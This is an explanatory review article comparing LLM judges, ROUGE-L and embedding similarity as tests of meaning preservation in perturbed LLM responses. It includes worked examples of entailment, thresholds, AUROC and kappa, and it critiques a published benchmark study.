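# LLM judges, ROUGE-L and embedding similarity as tests of whether a changed response keeps its meaning

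## The task and the three scores

Researchers who study large language models (LLMs, the programs behind chatbots) often change a text and then need to know whether it still means the same thing. They replace words with synonyms, add typing errors, paraphrase an answer, or reword a question and collect a new answer. The text a model first produced is the original response, and the changed text is the perturbed response. A perturbed response preserves the meaning when it makes the same claims as the original, with nothing of substance added, dropped or reversed. People can check this by reading both texts, but an experiment may contain thousands of pairs, so most researchers use an automatic score. Three are common: the verdict of an LLM judge, which is another language model; ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order; and embedding similarity, which compares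 two lists of numbers that a neural network computes from the texts.

### Why the meaning has to survive

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested reward models, which score responses so that developers can use the scores to train other models. They called a reward model robust if it gives similar scores to inputs with the same meaning, and then altered the inputs in 28 ways. The test only works if the alterations preserve meaning, since even a robust reward model can score "take 50 mg" and "take 500 mg" differently. Wu and colleagues concede that exact equivalence is hard to achieve (quotation marks around a response keep its meaning but arguably spoil its style), so they mostly apply the same alteration to a good response and a bad one and check whether the good one still scores higher.

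Bias experiments have the same weakness. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) studied the tendency of LLM judges to prefer their own answers, even wrong ones. When two words in a judge's own answer were replaced with synonyms, the judges picked their own wrong answers less often. The judges may have stopped recognising their own writing, or the swaps may have made the answers worse. To test this, Mahbub and Feng also showed the altered answers to judges that had not written them, and those judges changed their preferences much less. Human raters who compared 500 examples also found the two versions equal in quality. This suggests that the swaps did not make the answers worse, but it does not show that they preserved the meaning, since two equally good answers can differ in meaning.

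Tests of LLM judges depend even more directly on checking whether a changed response keeps its meaning. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) tests whether a judge changes its decision when a correct response is rewritten to be incorrect, and whether it keeps its decision when a response is only paraphrased. If a paraphrase accidentally reverses the meaning, the judge is right to change its decision, but the harness records a failure.

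### Edited responses and regenerated ones

One of the two ways to produce a perturbed response is to edit the original directly. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) did this with rules that alter only spelling and punctuation, and assumed, without checking each case, that every response kept its original label. With direct editing, the researcher knows exactly what changed, and most of the words usually stay the same. The extreme case is a minimal edit, which changes only one or a few words.

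In other studies the researcher changes the input or the model and collects a new response. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) studied systems that look up documents before they answer. It paraphrased the query, generated a second answer, and asked an LLM judge whether the two answers conveyed the same core information. Two such answers may share few words even when they agree. A difference in meaning is often the finding in these studies rather than a defect in the experiment, because it shows that the system is inconsistent.

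That reading requires the reworded question to ask the same thing as the original, so regeneration also requires checking that the input kept its meaning. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) uses an LLM judge for this check too. Even when the rewording is faithful, the cause of a difference between answers can be hard to identify. In the retrieval study, paraphrased queries often retrieved different documents, so some of the inconsistency arose before the model began generating an answer. Keeping the documents fixed made the answers more consistent but did not remove the variation.

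### What counts as the same meaning

The standard definition of a paraphrase uses entailment. *A Survey of Paraphrasing and Textual Entailment Methods* (Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis, 2009) says that one text entails another if a person who reads and trusts the first would infer that the second is most likely true. Two texts are paraphrases if each entails the other. "Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa" entails "Mona Lisa is the work of Leonardo da Vinci", but the second does not entail the first, because a work need not be a painting. In logical notation, where φ₁ and φ₂ are the meanings of the two texts and B is the knowledge that all speakers share, the texts are paraphrases if φ₁ and B together imply φ₂, and φ₂ and B together imply φ₁.

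Take the original response "The committee approved the budget on Monday."

- Delete "on Monday", and the original entails the new sentence but not the other way round: something has gone missing.
- Add "unanimously", and only the new sentence entails the original.
- Write "rejected" for "approved", and entailment fails in both directions.

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, add that the comparison must take context into account. "Paris." asserts nothing on its own, but as a reply to a question about the capital of France it entails "The capital of France is Paris." They automated the test with a natural language inference (NLI) model, which classifies one text as entailing, contradicting or neutral to another. They ran the model in both directions and accepted a pair only if both results were "entailment".

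Grewal, Bonilla and Bui (2024) argue in *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* that this is too strict. Their NLI model rejected three pairs of answers that they consider equivalent. In one pair, the second answer adds "in the body" to a statement that mitochondria supply energy to "the cells". In another, the second answer adds "like humans and dogs" to a statement about mammals. The answers in the third pair use different words to describe ice melting and then boiling.

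Not all of these examples count against the definition. The two answers about ice describe the same sequence of events, so the classifier seems to be wrong about that pair. Everyone knows that humans and dogs are mammals, so the shared knowledge B already covers that addition. The mitochondria pair is harder because "in the body" does narrow the claim, and someone has to decide whether the narrowing matters. *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022) also questions whether paraphrase and two-way entailment always coincide in practice. Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis themselves allow paraphrases to convey "almost" the same information. Two-way entailment still seems the right standard for a perturbation experiment, provided the researcher says which small differences to ignore.

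Graded similarity is a looser notion. In *SemEval-2017 Task 1*, Cer, Diab and colleagues (2017) describe a scale on which annotators score sentence pairs from 0 (completely dissimilar) to 5 (completely equivalent). At 4 some unimportant details may differ, and at 3 some important information may differ or be missing. A score of 1 means the sentences share only a topic, as when one describes a woman playing the violin and the other a young lady listening to the guitar. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, argues that the scale rests mainly on topic and leaves out negation. "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white" share a topic and nearly every word. The scale has no level for contradiction, so an annotator could defend several scores for that pair, and none would show that the sentences cannot both be true.

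Correctness differs from meaning preservation because it compares a response with a reference answer and ignores the original response. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, use the request "Name a continent on Earth", which has seven correct answers. If a model answers "Asia" and then "Africa", it is right both times, but the meaning of its answer has changed. A perfect paraphrase of a false answer keeps the meaning and is still false.

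### ROUGE-L

Lin, in *ROUGE*, proposed the score in 2004 as a way to grade machine-written summaries against human-written ones. The computation goes as follows.

1. Split both texts into words. Some researchers also reduce each word to its stem, so that "killed" matches "kill".
2. Find the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. A program does this by filling in a grid with a row for each word of one text and a column for each word of the other. Where the two words match, the cell takes the value of its upper-left neighbour plus one. Otherwise it takes the larger of the values above and to the left. The last cell holds the length of the LCS.
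3. Divide the LCS by the number of words in the original, m, to get recall, and by the number of words in the perturbed response, n, to get precision.
4. Combine recall R and precision P into F = (1 + β²)·R·P / (R + β²·P), where β sets how much recall counts.

Lin reports that the Document Understanding Conference, a summarisation contest, used a very large β, which leaves only recall. With that setting, a perturbed response could copy the original, add a paragraph of invented claims and still score 1. Researchers who compare paraphrases now usually take β = 1, which reduces the formula to F1 = 2·LCS/(m + n). For example, *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) computes the F-measure using a standard software library with stemming turned on.

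The committee sentence has seven words. Here it is against a reversal and a paraphrase:

| Perturbed response | LCS | Recall | Precision | ROUGE-L (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The committee rejected the budget on Monday. | 6 | 6/7 | 6/7 | 12/14 = 0.857 |
| On Monday the panel signed off on the spending plan. | 2 | 2/7 | 2/10 | 4/17 = 0.235 |

The reversal loses one of the seven words, and in a longer response it would lose a smaller share. The paraphrase contains "on", "Monday" and "the", but in a different order, so it shares at most two words with the original in the same order, such as "on Monday". ROUGE-L therefore ranks the sentence with the opposite meaning far above the paraphrase, which has the same meaning as the original if the context makes clear that the panel is the committee and the spending plan is the budget.

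Lin illustrates how ROUGE-L handles word order with the reference sentence "police killed the gunman". Against it, "police kill the gunman" scores 0.75 and "the gunman kill police" scores 0.5. Lin counts this difference in ROUGE-L's favour because ROUGE-2, which is based on pairs of adjacent words, gives both sentences the same score. That comparison is fair, but 0.5 is still high for a sentence that swaps the killer and the victim.

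### Embedding similarity

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a text. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, made sentence embeddings accurate and fast enough for everyday use. They started from BERT, a language model that normally compares two sentences by processing them together. Finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences this way takes about 50 million runs of the model, or about 65 hours. With one vector per sentence, the search takes about five seconds.

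To get the vector, the software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network then computes a vector for each token that also depends on the surrounding words. A pooling step combines the token vectors into one, averaging them by default. The resulting vector has the same length whether the text is a sentence or a paragraph.

The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors u and v, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖). For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a dot product of 24 and each has length 5, so their cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers instead of two. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and a cosine of 0 means they are at right angles.

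The cosine for the committee sentences can't be calculated by hand because it depends on the encoder, the network that produces the vectors. Reimers and Gurevych trained theirs on about a million sentence pairs labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral. But they evaluated it mainly on graded similarity, by comparing how its cosines ranked sentence pairs with how human ratings from 0 to 5 ranked them. They also point out that their design is limited because the encoder must map each sentence to a vector without access to the other, while BERT can compare the two word by word. McCabe and colleagues accordingly describe embedding similarity as a proxy for equivalence.

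### LLM judges

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) named the method "LLM-as-a-judge" in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. Their judges pick the better of two answers, grade a single answer, or grade an answer using a reference solution. All three tasks assess quality. To test for meaning preservation, a researcher keeps the same set-up but asks the judge whether the changed response means the same as the original.

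The researcher writes a prompt containing both texts, a definition of "same meaning" and often the question the texts respond to. The wording of the definition can change the result. The retrieval study asked for the same "core information", whereas *Same Question, Different Answers* required a reworded question to ask for "the exact same information". A response that leaves out "on Monday" might well pass under the looser wording and fail under the stricter one.

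The prompt also sets the form of the verdict, the simplest being a plain yes or no. With one of McCabe and colleagues' prompts, the judge labels an ordered pair of answers as entailment, contradiction or neutral, so two calls with the order swapped give the two-way test. In *PTEB* (2025), the judge instead rates similarity from 0.0 to 5.0 and returns only the number. The instructions describe 3.1 to 4.0 as "very similar with minor differences" and 4.0 to 5.0 as "essentially the same meaning", so a rating of exactly 4.0 fits both descriptions.

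Finally, a program has to extract the verdict from the judge's reply, and this sometimes fails. McCabe and colleagues had their judge put its rating between tags because an earlier study had found a small share of ratings hard to extract. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* counted 35 failures, less than 0.04% of its cases, and put them all in the category "none". That choice hardly matters with so few failures, but with more, it would matter whether the researcher counted unreadable verdicts as "same" or "different".

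### From a score to a decision

ROUGE-L, the cosine and a graded judge all produce numbers, so a researcher who wants a yes or no must choose a threshold. Kuhn and colleagues chose 0.3 for short factual answers, counting an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score against the reference answer was higher. On the committee sentences, that threshold would accept the reversal and reject the paraphrase.

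Accepting the reversal is a missed change, because the pair passes even though the meaning differs. Rejecting the paraphrase is a false alarm. Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. Suppose three pairs with the same meaning score 0.95, 0.70 and 0.24, and two pairs with changed meaning score 0.86 and 0.20. A threshold of 0.5 gives one missed change (0.86) and one false alarm (0.24). Raising it to 0.9 removes the missed change but adds a second false alarm (0.70). Lowering it to 0.22 removes both false alarms but accepts the 0.86 pair again.

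AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen same-meaning pair scores higher than a randomly chosen changed pair. It doesn't depend on a threshold. The three same-meaning pairs and two changed pairs above give 3 × 2 = 6 comparisons. The same-meaning pair at 0.95 scores higher in both of its comparisons, and the pairs at 0.70 and 0.24 each score higher in one, so the AUROC is 4/6, or 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5. The two committee sentences on their own give 0, because the changed sentence scores higher in their only comparison.

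A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a chosen threshold will work well. If every same-meaning pair scored above 0.92 and every changed pair scored between 0.85 and 0.90, the AUROC would be 1, yet a threshold of 0.8 would accept every pair. The range of scores does differ between encoders. Cao found that one family gave cosines between 0.6 and 1 even to pairs that people had rated very dissimilar.

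Yes-or-no verdicts need another measure, such as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. Its formula is κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Zheng and colleagues report that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other, but how impressive that is depends on how much agreement chance alone would produce.

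Suppose a judge and a human each label 90 of 100 pairs "same". Both label 82 pairs "same" and 2 pairs "different", so pₒ is 0.84. Two raters who labelled pairs at random in those proportions would agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.11, which is barely better than chance. If each had labelled 50 pairs "same" and 50 "different", chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 84 agreements would give a kappa of 0.68.

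## What follows from the definitions

### How little one word moves ROUGE-L

Replacing one word of an n-word response leaves n words, of which n − 1 still match the original in order, so ROUGE-L recall, precision and F1 are all (n − 1)/n. Inserting "not" lowers F1 even less. All n original words remain in order and the changed response has n + 1 words, so F1 = 2n/(2n + 1).

| Words in the original | One word replaced | "not" inserted |
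|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.857 | 0.933 |
| 50 | 0.980 | 0.990 |
| 200 | 0.995 | 0.9975 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.9995 |

The longer the response, the closer ROUGE-L scores a one-word reversal of meaning to a perfect 1. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because ROUGE-L treats all unmatched words alike. In a 200-word response, changing "approved" to "rejected" and changing it to "passed" both score exactly 0.995, so a threshold of 0.998 would reject both. On a set of one-word synonym and antonym swaps in texts of equal length, every swap would get the same score, and the AUROC would be 0.5 (a tie counts as half).

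Replacing k words of an n-word response leaves a common subsequence of at least n − k words, so the ROUGE-L score is at least 1 − k/n. With a threshold of 0.9, someone could replace any 19 words of a 200-word response, including the names and figures, and it would still pass.

A full paraphrase can score 0 on ROUGE-L, as with "Physicians cure illness" and "Doctors heal disease", which share no words. The score can also drop to 0.5 when a response keeps every word but its two halves are swapped, even if the halves make independent points and the swap doesn't change the meaning.

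We should therefore expect bad rankings like that of the committee sentences in general. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) points out that people usually negate a sentence by adding or swapping a word, whereas a faithful restatement replaces many words. The paper attributes this to language itself, since speakers form a negative by modifying an affirmative sentence rather than composing a new one.

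### One vector for topic, wording and truth

Embedding similarity has no comparable formula for how much an edit changes the score, because an encoder could in principle place the "approved" and "rejected" sentences anywhere. But a single vector has to represent the topic, the wording and the claim, and the cosine combines the agreement on all three.

A toy encoder that represents each sentence with three numbers shows how embedding similarity can go wrong. The first number stands for the topic, the second for the wording, and the third for whether the committee approved or rejected the budget.

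- Original: (1, 0.2, 0.1)
- Paraphrase: (1, −0.2, 0.1)
- Reversal: (1, 0.2, −0.1)

All three vectors have a squared length of 1.05. The cosine with the original is 0.97/1.05, or 0.92, for the paraphrase and 1.03/1.05, or 0.98, for the reversal. The sign of the third number separates approval from rejection, yet the reversal scores higher than the paraphrase because wording accounts for more of the vector's length than truth does. Real encoders don't reserve one number for each property, but the same imbalance can arise between directions that combine many numbers.

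Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, argue that bad weighting is not the only problem. They consider a search system that should accept a text only if it expresses the same proposition as the query. They examine three kinds of small edit: changing which noun a modifier belongs to, changing who did what to whom, and changing a negation or its scope. They assume ordinary embedding similarity, where every vector is scaled to length 1 and the system decides by cosine alone. They claim that if the encoder also keeps texts close to the concepts they mention, no fixed margin can separate all such edits from paraphrases, so any threshold will miss some changes or raise false alarms.

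The argument rests on addition. A text that mentions two concepts should lie close to both and far from everything else, and the best place for it is roughly the sum of the two concept vectors, scaled back to length 1:

e(x₁x₂) ≈ (e(x₁) + e(x₂)) / ‖e(x₁) + e(x₂)‖

If an encoder represented a sentence by adding the vectors of its concepts, "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" would get the same vector, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms.

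Ralev and colleagues call their theorem informal and rely on *Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2025) for the proof. CLIP places images and captions in a shared vector space, and the proof concerns spaces of that kind. It seems to carry over only in part to pairs of responses. Kang and colleagues derive the sum by finding the position that maximises similarity to the two concepts and minimises similarity to all others. But their starting condition requires only that an image of a cat and a dog be closer to "cat" than to some object that isn't in it. Points near the sum can satisfy this too, and an encoder could use the small offset to record which word plays which role.

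Kang and colleagues' condition for negation is also much stronger than a meaning test needs. It requires "The horse is not white" to be closer to a sentence about interest rates than to "The horse is white". Together with their conditions on attributes, this forces the vector of a negated text to be the exact opposite of the original's. Two negated texts would then be exactly as similar as the two originals, because (−u)·(−v) = u·v. But Kang and colleagues require the negated texts to be more similar, so their conditions contradict each other. A researcher checking paraphrases only needs the negation to score lower than the paraphrases, and this part of the proof doesn't rule that out.

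*On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) contains a different impossibility result. For any fixed number of embedding dimensions, there are sets of documents that no query can return together as its top results. This limits embedding-based search, but it doesn't show that any particular pair of texts must have similar embeddings.

### Whether the information is missing or underused

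Experiments on CLIP itself count against the strongest reading of the proof. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, trained linear classifiers on CLIP's text vectors to name the colour of a given object in captions such as "blue cylinder and red cube". On combinations of colour and object absent from the training data, accuracy was 0.99 to 1.00, compared with 0.12 or 0.25 for guessing. The vectors therefore contain information about which colour belongs to which object. But when the researchers used the cosine to choose between the right caption for an image and one with the colours swapped, accuracy was 0.50 to 0.56, which is about chance.

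*Similarity Is Not Logic* (Alshehri, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with negation. Putting "not" in front of a concept shifted CLIP's text vector in a fairly consistent direction, but so weakly that queries like "a dog" and "no dog" ranked images almost identically (rank correlation 0.94). Both studies matched images with text, so their failure rates are weak evidence of how often the cosine similarity of two responses will mislead.

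Cao's work on text-only encoders is closer to the task. Cao left the encoders unchanged and gave each dimension of the vector a weight, learned from triples of a text, its paraphrase and its negation. The test was to pick the true paraphrase from three candidates that mixed negations with antonyms, so guessing would score 33%. With 200 training examples, the weights raised the average accuracy of eight encoders from 59% to 74%, which still left about a quarter of the answers wrong. Because the encoders were unchanged, the improvement means that their vectors already contained some of the information needed and that plain cosine similarity underused it.

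A low cosine can also mislead. *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (Nastase and Merlo, 2025) compares two vectors for each sentence from the same network, one made by averaging the token vectors and one taken from a special summary token. For the model Electra, the two vectors had a cosine near zero, but classifiers performed about equally well with either. Electra's developers didn't train it to produce comparable sentence vectors, so this is an extreme case.

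In one study, better training only partly fixed the cosine. Ralev and colleagues fine-tuned four encoders on search questions, with and without about 24,000 added examples of small edits that change the meaning. The added examples lowered the cosines for negated sentences and reversed spatial relations, but separated swapped modifiers and roles less clearly. Search quality fell by 8–9% for three small encoders and by 40% for a larger one. Ralev and colleagues take this as evidence that sensitivity to small edits competes with grouping texts by topic.

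Some of the damage may instead come from how the added examples were built. In each one, the text that the encoder had to keep close to the original was an exact copy of it, so none of these examples included a reworded sentence with the same meaning. Anyone who only wants to check whether meaning survived might also accept a worse search engine in exchange for a better test.

### The funding sentence

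Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026), in *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, give a striking example of the problem. The original sentence, from US federal regulations, begins by announcing that additional funding "may be available" for a grant programme. They compared it with two edited versions, using the encoder SONAR:

| Edit | Cosine with the original |
|---|---|
| "may very well be available" | 0.96 |
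| "may not be available" | 0.98 |

So the negated version scored higher than the near-paraphrase. A threshold that accepts the harmless edit must accept the harmful one too.

This example uses only one sentence and one encoder, and the comparison isn't quite even because "very well" adds two words and "not" adds one. The original has 44 words, so ROUGE-L is 88/90 = 0.978 for the first edit and 88/89 = 0.989 for the second, the same order as SONAR's scores. The example therefore can't show whether SONAR underrates negation or just responds to the amount of added text. "May" and "may not" also contrast less than "approved" and "rejected", since funding that may be available also may not be.

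*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* objects to tests in which every reversal is a small edit and every paraphrase is a thorough rewording. On such a test, a score that merely tracks shared words will rate reversals as closer to the original than paraphrases, so it will look worse than blind to negation. The paper suggests that the belief that embeddings cannot represent negation may have come from tests like these. A fair test also needs reversals in new words and responses that keep the meaning in nearly the same words.

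### Distance formulas and chains of edits

Some researchers replace the cosine with Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between the ends of two vectors. Schubert (2021), in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity*, sets out how the two are related. For any vectors u and v, ‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2u·v. If both have length 1, the dot product is the cosine and the formula becomes

‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2cos θ

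For vectors of length 1, a higher cosine always means a shorter Euclidean distance, so the two measures rank every set of pairs identically and have the same AUROC. The funding sentence is closer to its negated version (0.20) than to the near-paraphrase (0.28), as it is by cosine. A cosine threshold of 0.90 is equivalent to a distance threshold of 0.447. Any reported gain from Euclidean distance must therefore come from unequal vector lengths, which can change the rankings, or from a better-placed threshold.

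Thresholds have another weakness when edits are chained. Suppose a researcher paraphrases a response, paraphrases the result, and compares each version only with the one before it. If each step has a cosine of exactly 0.90, each turns the vector by about 25.8 degrees. Two turns in the same direction add up to 51.7 degrees, and the cosine between the first and last versions is

cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1 = 2(0.81) − 1 = 0.62

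Suppose a response is changed in steps, and each version has an embedding cosine of 0.9 with the one before it, which just meets a threshold of 0.9. Schubert proves that after two steps, the cosine with the original can be as low as 0.62. A third step in the same direction would lower it to 0.22, although every individual comparison passed. Steps will rarely all go in the same direction, but even if the second turn is at right angles to the first, the cosine with the original is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is below the threshold.

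The same thing happens with ROUGE-L. If each step replaces a different word of a 200-word response, every version scores 0.995 against the previous one, but after 200 steps the response may have none of its original words left. Strict two-way entailment doesn't drift like this, because if A and B entail each other, and B and C do too, then so do A and C. But if a researcher allows small differences at each step, they can add up. Comparing every version with the original response avoids the problem for all three scores.

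### What the judge's prompt decides

There is no formula for how much an LLM judge's verdict changes when one word changes. ROUGE-L (with β = 1) and cosine similarity both give a text a score of 1 against itself, and their scores stay the same when the two texts are swapped. Neither property is guaranteed for an LLM judge. However, the judge processes both texts together, so it can compare "approved" with "rejected" directly. Only experiments can establish how reliably it does so.

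The experiments need an agreed answer to compare the verdicts with, and that depends on what counts as meaning. Besides omissions, such as a missing "on Monday", the prompt has to settle changes like these:

- "It was on Monday that the committee approved the budget." (emphasis)
- "The committee finally approved the budget on Monday." (tone)
- "The committee appears to have approved the budget on Monday." (hedging)

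Two-way entailment accepts the change of emphasis and rejects the hedge. "Finally" is harder to classify because it hints at a delay. A judge that checks only for the same core information could reasonably accept all three. If the prompt doesn't specify how to treat these cases, the judge's decisions will depend on its training in ways the researcher won't know.

A prompt can also test for something other than meaning. Kersting and colleagues used an LLM to reword regulations and another prompt to check the results. The check accepted a sentence only if it kept the meaning, wasn't an exact copy, and made "only a slight wording change rather than a broad paraphrase". Those rules suited their experiment, which needed light edits, but they also reject a perfect paraphrase in new words. The share of rejected sentences therefore can't be used to estimate how often the rewording changed the meaning.

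Li, Wu and Cui (2026), in *Verifiable but Not Predictable*, measured how much such a definition can matter. They used an NLI model, a simpler kind of judge, to decide whether a short statement belongs to a given Wikipedia sentence. It was right for 92.8% of 4,567 pairs. Its mistakes clustered in statements of the form "X is a …". It wrongly accepted 43% of these when they didn't belong, compared with 11.7% of other statements that didn't belong. In one pair it accepted, the sentence was about how "he" began an acting career in short films, and the statement was "Timothée Chalamet is an actor". A reader can tell who "he" is from the surrounding article, but not from the sentence alone. Li and colleagues counted the acceptance as an error because their definition allowed only the sentence itself, but it would be correct with the article as context.

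## Controlled edits of single sentences

The most direct way to find out what a score misses is to change a short text in a known way and score the edited version against the original. PAWS (2019), an early collection for this purpose, contains pairs of sentences that share most of their words but don't always have the same meaning. According to *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, models failed on the pairs with different meanings until researchers trained them on such examples. Later experiments separate the edits by kind to show whether a score misses negations, swapped roles or something else.

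### Five edits of the same descriptions

Nikiema, Djiré and colleagues (2025), in *How Small Transformation Expose the Weakness of Semantic Similarity Measures*, tested all three scores on the same pairs, among 18 measures for text and computer code. Their text came from CoNaLa, a set of 2,299 short descriptions of programming tasks from the website Stack Overflow. An automatic tool made five edited versions of each description, and they kept the 1,563 descriptions for which every edit worked. They also paired descriptions of unrelated tasks. The LLM judges had to rate each pair's similarity from 0 to 1, put it in a category such as "equivalent" or "opposed", and give a reason. The average scores were:

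| Pair | Desired score | ROUGE-L | all-mpnet | text-embedding-3-large | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | high | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| French translation | high | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Negation | low | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Antonyms | low | 0.34 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Shuffled words | low | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
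| Unrelated | low | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.46 |

The encoder all-mpnet, a widely used descendant of Sentence-BERT, rated negated descriptions as more similar to the original, on average, than descriptions with synonyms. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large rated the two almost equally. With either encoder, a similarity threshold low enough to accept a typical synonym pair will also accept, or nearly accept, a typical negation. Antonyms scored only 0.06 or 0.07 lower than synonyms on average, and the scores of individual pairs probably overlap. Both encoders gave unrelated text clearly lower scores.

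The judges scored negations and antonyms far below synonyms. But GPT-4o's scores averaged only 0.72 for synonym pairs and 0.62 for translations. Nikiema and colleagues expect a good measure to give equivalent pairs at least 0.8, and a test with that threshold would wrongly flag the average pair of either kind as changed in meaning.

Some of those low scores may be correct, because an automatic synonym tool can pick the wrong sense of a word, such as replacing "string" with "cord" in a programming task. Human ratings could settle this. Nikiema and colleagues had people rate 163 pairs of each kind from 0 to 4, but they do not report the ratings separately for each kind.

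An average score also doesn't show how often a judge is wrong. If negated descriptions average 0.29, nearly all of them may have scored about 0.29, and a threshold of 0.5 would reject those. But it's also possible that 29% scored 1 and the rest scored 0, and the same threshold would then miss more than a quarter of the changes.

### Problems with the published figures

The ROUGE-L column can't come from the ordinary formula, because it gives shuffled descriptions an average of 0.00. Shuffling a description keeps all its words, so TF-IDF, which ignores word order, gave these pairs 1.00. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts. When both texts contain the same n words, that sequence has at least one word, so the score must be at least 1/n, or 0.10 for a ten-word description. BLEU, which counts runs of consecutive words that both texts contain,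 averaged 0.84 on the same pairs, which suggests that whole phrases survived the shuffling and that the true ROUGE-L is much higher.

The average ROUGE-L score for negation, 0.64, also looks too low. Nikiema and colleagues give the example of "sort the list" and "do not sort the list". The second sentence keeps all three original words and has five in total, so ROUGE-L is 6/8 = 0.75, and a longer description negated the same way would score higher. The formula is a better guide here than the published measurements, and it makes ROUGE-L look worse at catching negation than they do.

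The paper also announces seven kinds of text pair but defines six, and numbers them differently in different places. The labels in the table above follow the results section, and all-mpnet's 0.88 also appears under "negation" in a later table that names the categories. The paper describes shuffling as an edit that keeps the meaning, then counts high scores for shuffled text as errors. Neither treatment fits every case, since shuffling "convert a list to a string" can give either nonsense or the opposite conversion.

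The judges' scores also change between two tables that supposedly use the same simple prompt. For unrelated descriptions, GPT-4o averages 0.27 in one table and 0.00 in the other, and DeepSeek-V3 averages 0.46 and 0.11. GPT-4o's average for synonyms changes from 0.72 to 0.79. Because the scores shift this much, small differences between judges aren't worth interpreting. The large gap between negations and synonyms appears in both tables.

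The paper claims that some embedding methods rated opposites as similar "up to 99.9% of the time". This seems to be a misreading of an average score. CodeBERT, an encoder for computer code, had an average cosine of 0.999 on altered programs, but that isn't an error rate, which would require a threshold for counting two texts as similar.

### Altered code and Euclidean distance

The code experiment has more reliable labels for which edits changed meaning than the text experiment does. Nikiema and colleagues swapped operators in working programs, such as plus for minus or "greater than" for "at most", and ran tests to confirm that the behaviour had changed. They also made harmless edits, such as renaming variables, and confirmed that the programs still passed. For CodeBERT, they compared cosine similarity with a similarity based on Euclidean distance.

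| Pair of programs | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | CodeBERT, cosine | CodeBERT, Euclidean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless edits | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.998 | 0.688 |
| Same task, different language | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.992 | 0.595 |
| Same task, simple and complex solutions | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.98 | not reported |
| Altered operators | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.999 | 0.758 |
| Different tasks | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.966 | 0.331 |

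Nikiema and colleagues call the judges' middling scores for altered code "appropriate uncertainty". That is hard to accept, because tests had already established whether each program's behavior had changed. GPT-4o gave programs whose behavior had changed about the same score (0.62) as simple and complex programs whose behavior had not (0.63), and DeepSeek-V3 scored the changed programs higher than the unchanged ones. The judges were asked to rate similarity, and a program with one changed operator is similar to the original in most respects. Asking whether the two programs behave identically might have produced very different scores.

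The paper's other main claim is that replacing cosine with Euclidean distance improves results by 24–66%. These percentages are the drops in CodeBERT's scores for altered programs (from 0.999 to 0.758) and for different tasks (from 0.966 to 0.331). But scores for equivalent programs also fell, by 31% after harmless edits and by 40% across languages. Altered programs, whose scores fell least, still score higher on average than harmlessly edited ones (0.758 versus 0.688), so any threshold that accepts the average harmless edit also accepts the average altered program.

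Switching to Euclidean distance changed the text encoders' average scores by no more than 0.03, and for vectors of length 1 it cannot change the ranking. Nikiema and colleagues also report a gain of 20–25% for text from Jaccard similarity, a measure of set overlap that they applied to the vectors. They list scores only for negated, antonym and shuffled pairs, so readers can't tell whether the scores for synonyms fell by as much.

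### Examples and step-by-step prompts

Nikiema and colleagues also gave three judges different prompts. The simple prompt contained only instructions and scoring guidelines. The few-shot prompt added six worked examples for each kind of pair. The step-by-step prompt told the judge to identify the key concepts, compare their meanings and assess the logical relationship before choosing a score.

| Judge | Prompt | Synonyms | Translation | Negation | Antonyms |
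|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | simple | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | few-shot | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | step-by-step | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
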